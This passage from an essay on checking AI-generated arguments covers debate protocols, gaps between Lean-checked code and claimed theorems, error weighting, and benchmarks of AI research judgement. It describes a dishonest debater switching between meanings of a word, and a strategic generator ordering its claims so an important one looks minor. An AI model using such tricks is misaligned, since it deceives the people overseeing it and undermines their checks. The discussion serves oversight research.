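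Each new argument for B raises a new version of B, because someone can ask whether the argument's claims establish B. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts the premises of a short proof but asks for another premise to be written down, stating that they imply the conclusion. It then asks for a premise stating that the enlarged set implies the conclusion, and so on without end.

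The debate rules end the regress by limiting the number of rounds. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it. So there is a procedure, but its last step needs a person to see whether something follows. The rounds are useful if they lead to a smaller question, which happens quickly when the dispute is over whether two ranges of numbers leave a gap. In the debate about water squirting from two pipes, the debaters would have had to settle whether to start from energy or from pressure, and that question may be no easier after five rounds than after one.

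Barnes and colleagues' rules also don't specify which challenged objection the next round should pursue, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater pick it. They also didn't find a good rule for what a judge should infer from a concession. They told judges to assume that a conceded objection would probably have succeeded, but they were fairly sure this was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better than 10% chance of success, and an honest debater may concede a weak objection because contesting it is riskier than accepting it.

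### Words with more than one meaning

In one of the physics debates, air escapes from a bubble inside a floating iceberg. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The first step is true only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, and the second follows only if it includes the trapped air. The debater used whichever meaning suited the point under attack. A checker who verified the two steps separately could pass both, because each is right on one reading.

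Cross-examination helps here because it makes the debater choose a meaning before knowing which step the opponent will attack. Barnes and colleagues give an example in which a debater falsely claims that there are five primes up to 10. The debater correctly counts three up to 5, then claims two more "between 5 and 10". The opponent asks an earlier copy of the debater whether this range includes 5, and either answer shows the judge where the argument fails. If the range excludes 5, its only prime is 7, so the claim of two is false. If it includes 5, it does contain two primes, but the total counts 5 twice.

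This method works only if there is a question that settles what the term means. Barnes and colleagues found that even "displacement" had many reasonable readings, and they expect more trouble with concepts unfamiliar to the judge. If a term takes more text to explain than the judge can read, some ambiguity will remain for a dishonest debater to use.

### What a computer-checked proof leaves open

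Mathematics offers the best test of how far a procedure can go. Lean's *kernel*, a small program, checks every step of a proof, so no one has to choose which steps to check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Running the check takes only computing power. But a proof assistant cannot guarantee "that the statement means what the mathematician meant", according to the university course notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*.

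Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. A two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that weakens a theorem is more dangerous, because the proof then goes through and the reader believes that it established something stronger.

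According to Xena, about 38 of the roughly 290 results that came with Lean code in OpenAI's October release had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. The claimed result in one of these papers is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that the check covered the conjecture.

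An earlier case concerned the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In January 2026 someone claimed to have a formal proof. A participant in the Lean users' forum looked up the formal statement of the problem on which the claim relied (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026). The statement came from a collection he remembered as mostly AI-generated and full of issues, so he concluded, without checking the proof, that it was probably wrong.

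OpenAI released its own solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, with a Lean version. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code reflects a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the mismatch probably doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the paper's argument, because Lean checked a different one.

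Comparing a formal statement with the intended one can be quick or very slow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude runs to about 17 million lines, but the hypothesis is one sentence about where a well-known function equals zero. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library included the statement in their checks before they endorsed the proof.

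The classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, is much harder to compare. Its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. According to Xena, nobody is known to have claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. One wrong definition can change the theorem, but if a single line were wrong, a random sample of ten lines would include it only about once in 560 attempts.

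In Xena's view, the best evidence that this statement is right is that Axiom Math's code proves it. According to the theorem, every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition replaced one of the groups with something else, the list would have a gap and the theorem would be false. The proof therefore tests many definitions at once. However, it wouldn't expose a definition so broad that it adds extra groups to the list, because a longer list only makes the theorem easier to prove.

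Could an AI system make the comparison? Kevin Buzzard says in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) that he has always resisted trusting AI to formalise definitions. He also recalls how much work definitions can take. When the mathematician Peter Scholze set the Lean community a technical theorem to verify, the community needed six months to formalise its eight-page core, which used only undergraduate-level objects, and then more than a year for the remaining ten lines, which used more advanced objects.

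Bastounis and colleagues have a more general objection. They prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than any computational problem, where difficulty is measured by how many nested limits an algorithm needs to reach the right answer. The halting problem, which asks whether a program will ever stop, needs one limit, because a computer can run the program for longer and longer, guessing "never" until the program stops. For ambiguous mathematical text, no finite number of limits is enough.

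This rules out a translator that is right about every possible text, but a particular theorem can still be translated correctly, just as programmers can show that a particular program stops even though the halting problem is undecidable. For a single theorem, the usual obstacle is that someone who knows what the author meant has to read the formal version.

Experts can disagree about what a term should mean. According to a post in the Zulip Chat Archive, the logician Sergei Artemov argues that the standard formal definitions of "provability" and "consistency" don't capture what David Hilbert had in mind. Using a different formalisation, he gives a proof within ordinary arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem seems to rule out. A computer can check proofs under either definition, but mathematicians have to decide which one answers Hilbert's question.

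### How much an error matters

The weighted rule needs damage figures that the text of an argument doesn't contain. A clause about who owns a patent may be worth millions to a buyer who plans to license it and nothing to one who only wants the building. The buyer has to explain their plans, but a sentence is enough, and an AI system other than the generator can then assign figures to all 200 clauses faster than a person could.

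More of the choice depends on judgment when an error would harm several people differently. In a contract for a city's water supply, a mistake about price hurts the treasury, while a mistake about testing hurts residents. A program can calculate the best probability of checking each clause once someone has put both harms on one scale. Choosing that scale means deciding how much each party's losses count, and a more accurate model wouldn't remove the need for that decision.

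### Deciding whether a sample is enough

Once the list of claims and the rule for combining them are fixed, a program can calculate the sensitivity. This is harder when the argument's author never wrote down how the claims combine. A checker could then ask a reader, one claim at a time, whether the conclusion would stand if that claim were false. A checker who asked about only a few random claims would usually miss a fragile one, such as A in the redundant example, just as random checks usually miss a single false claim.

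The reader can ask this about all 67 claims, because seeing what role a paper plays takes far less time than verifying it. But asking about each claim separately doesn't reveal whether papers depend on each other. The 66 papers form 2,145 pairs, too many for a person to compare, though software could search them for shared data sets. If the papers don't name their data, the common source is another omission from the list, and no calculation from the listed claims will reveal it. A calculated sensitivity of 4.88 is therefore only as reliable as the reader's grounds for thinking the list includes every shared weakness.

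### Can AI supply the missing judgement?

Some of these steps require a good sense of what matters but don't depend on private wishes or disputed values. AI systems might take those over. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related ability by showing models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

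Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on other tests but scored near chance on this one, and the lowest score was about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, and even the best result is at the edge of that range.

Baig and colleagues computed the human figure only on pairs in which one researcher, after a discussion, felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They compared that researcher's preference with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in the discussion. Before the discussions and without this filter, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time on proposals that answered the same question. A checking rule that relies on "what an expert considers important" may therefore give different results with different experts.

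In 17% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a second reading can fix. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment might settle. But 21% arose because they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, or combined them differently. Such disagreements can persist even when both researchers have understood everything correctly.

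Neither the models nor the people had ideal conditions. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 reasoned in very little text and couldn't search the web. Fable 5's score did rise with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

The results are only indirect evidence about choosing claims to check. Preferring one proposal to another is different from finding the step where a proof fails, and AI systems have found many errors that human reviewers missed. The researchers' preferences also served as the correct answers, so a model with better judgement would have lost points for disagreeing with them. No author was trying to hide anything, but one finding does apply to strategic generators. Changing the order of the two proposals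 shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A generator chooses the order of its claims, so it could use such a bias to make an important claim look minor.

Choosing experiments on a limited budget is a closer comparison. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems and a fixed amount of computing time. The model designed each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to decide what to try next. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, beat the best human attempts, reaching the same scores with less than half the computing time. So AI is not always worse than people at research judgement. But each choice in *TasteVal* produced a result that the model could learn from, whereas a checker who overlooks a missing assumption gets no such signal, because all the checks still pass.
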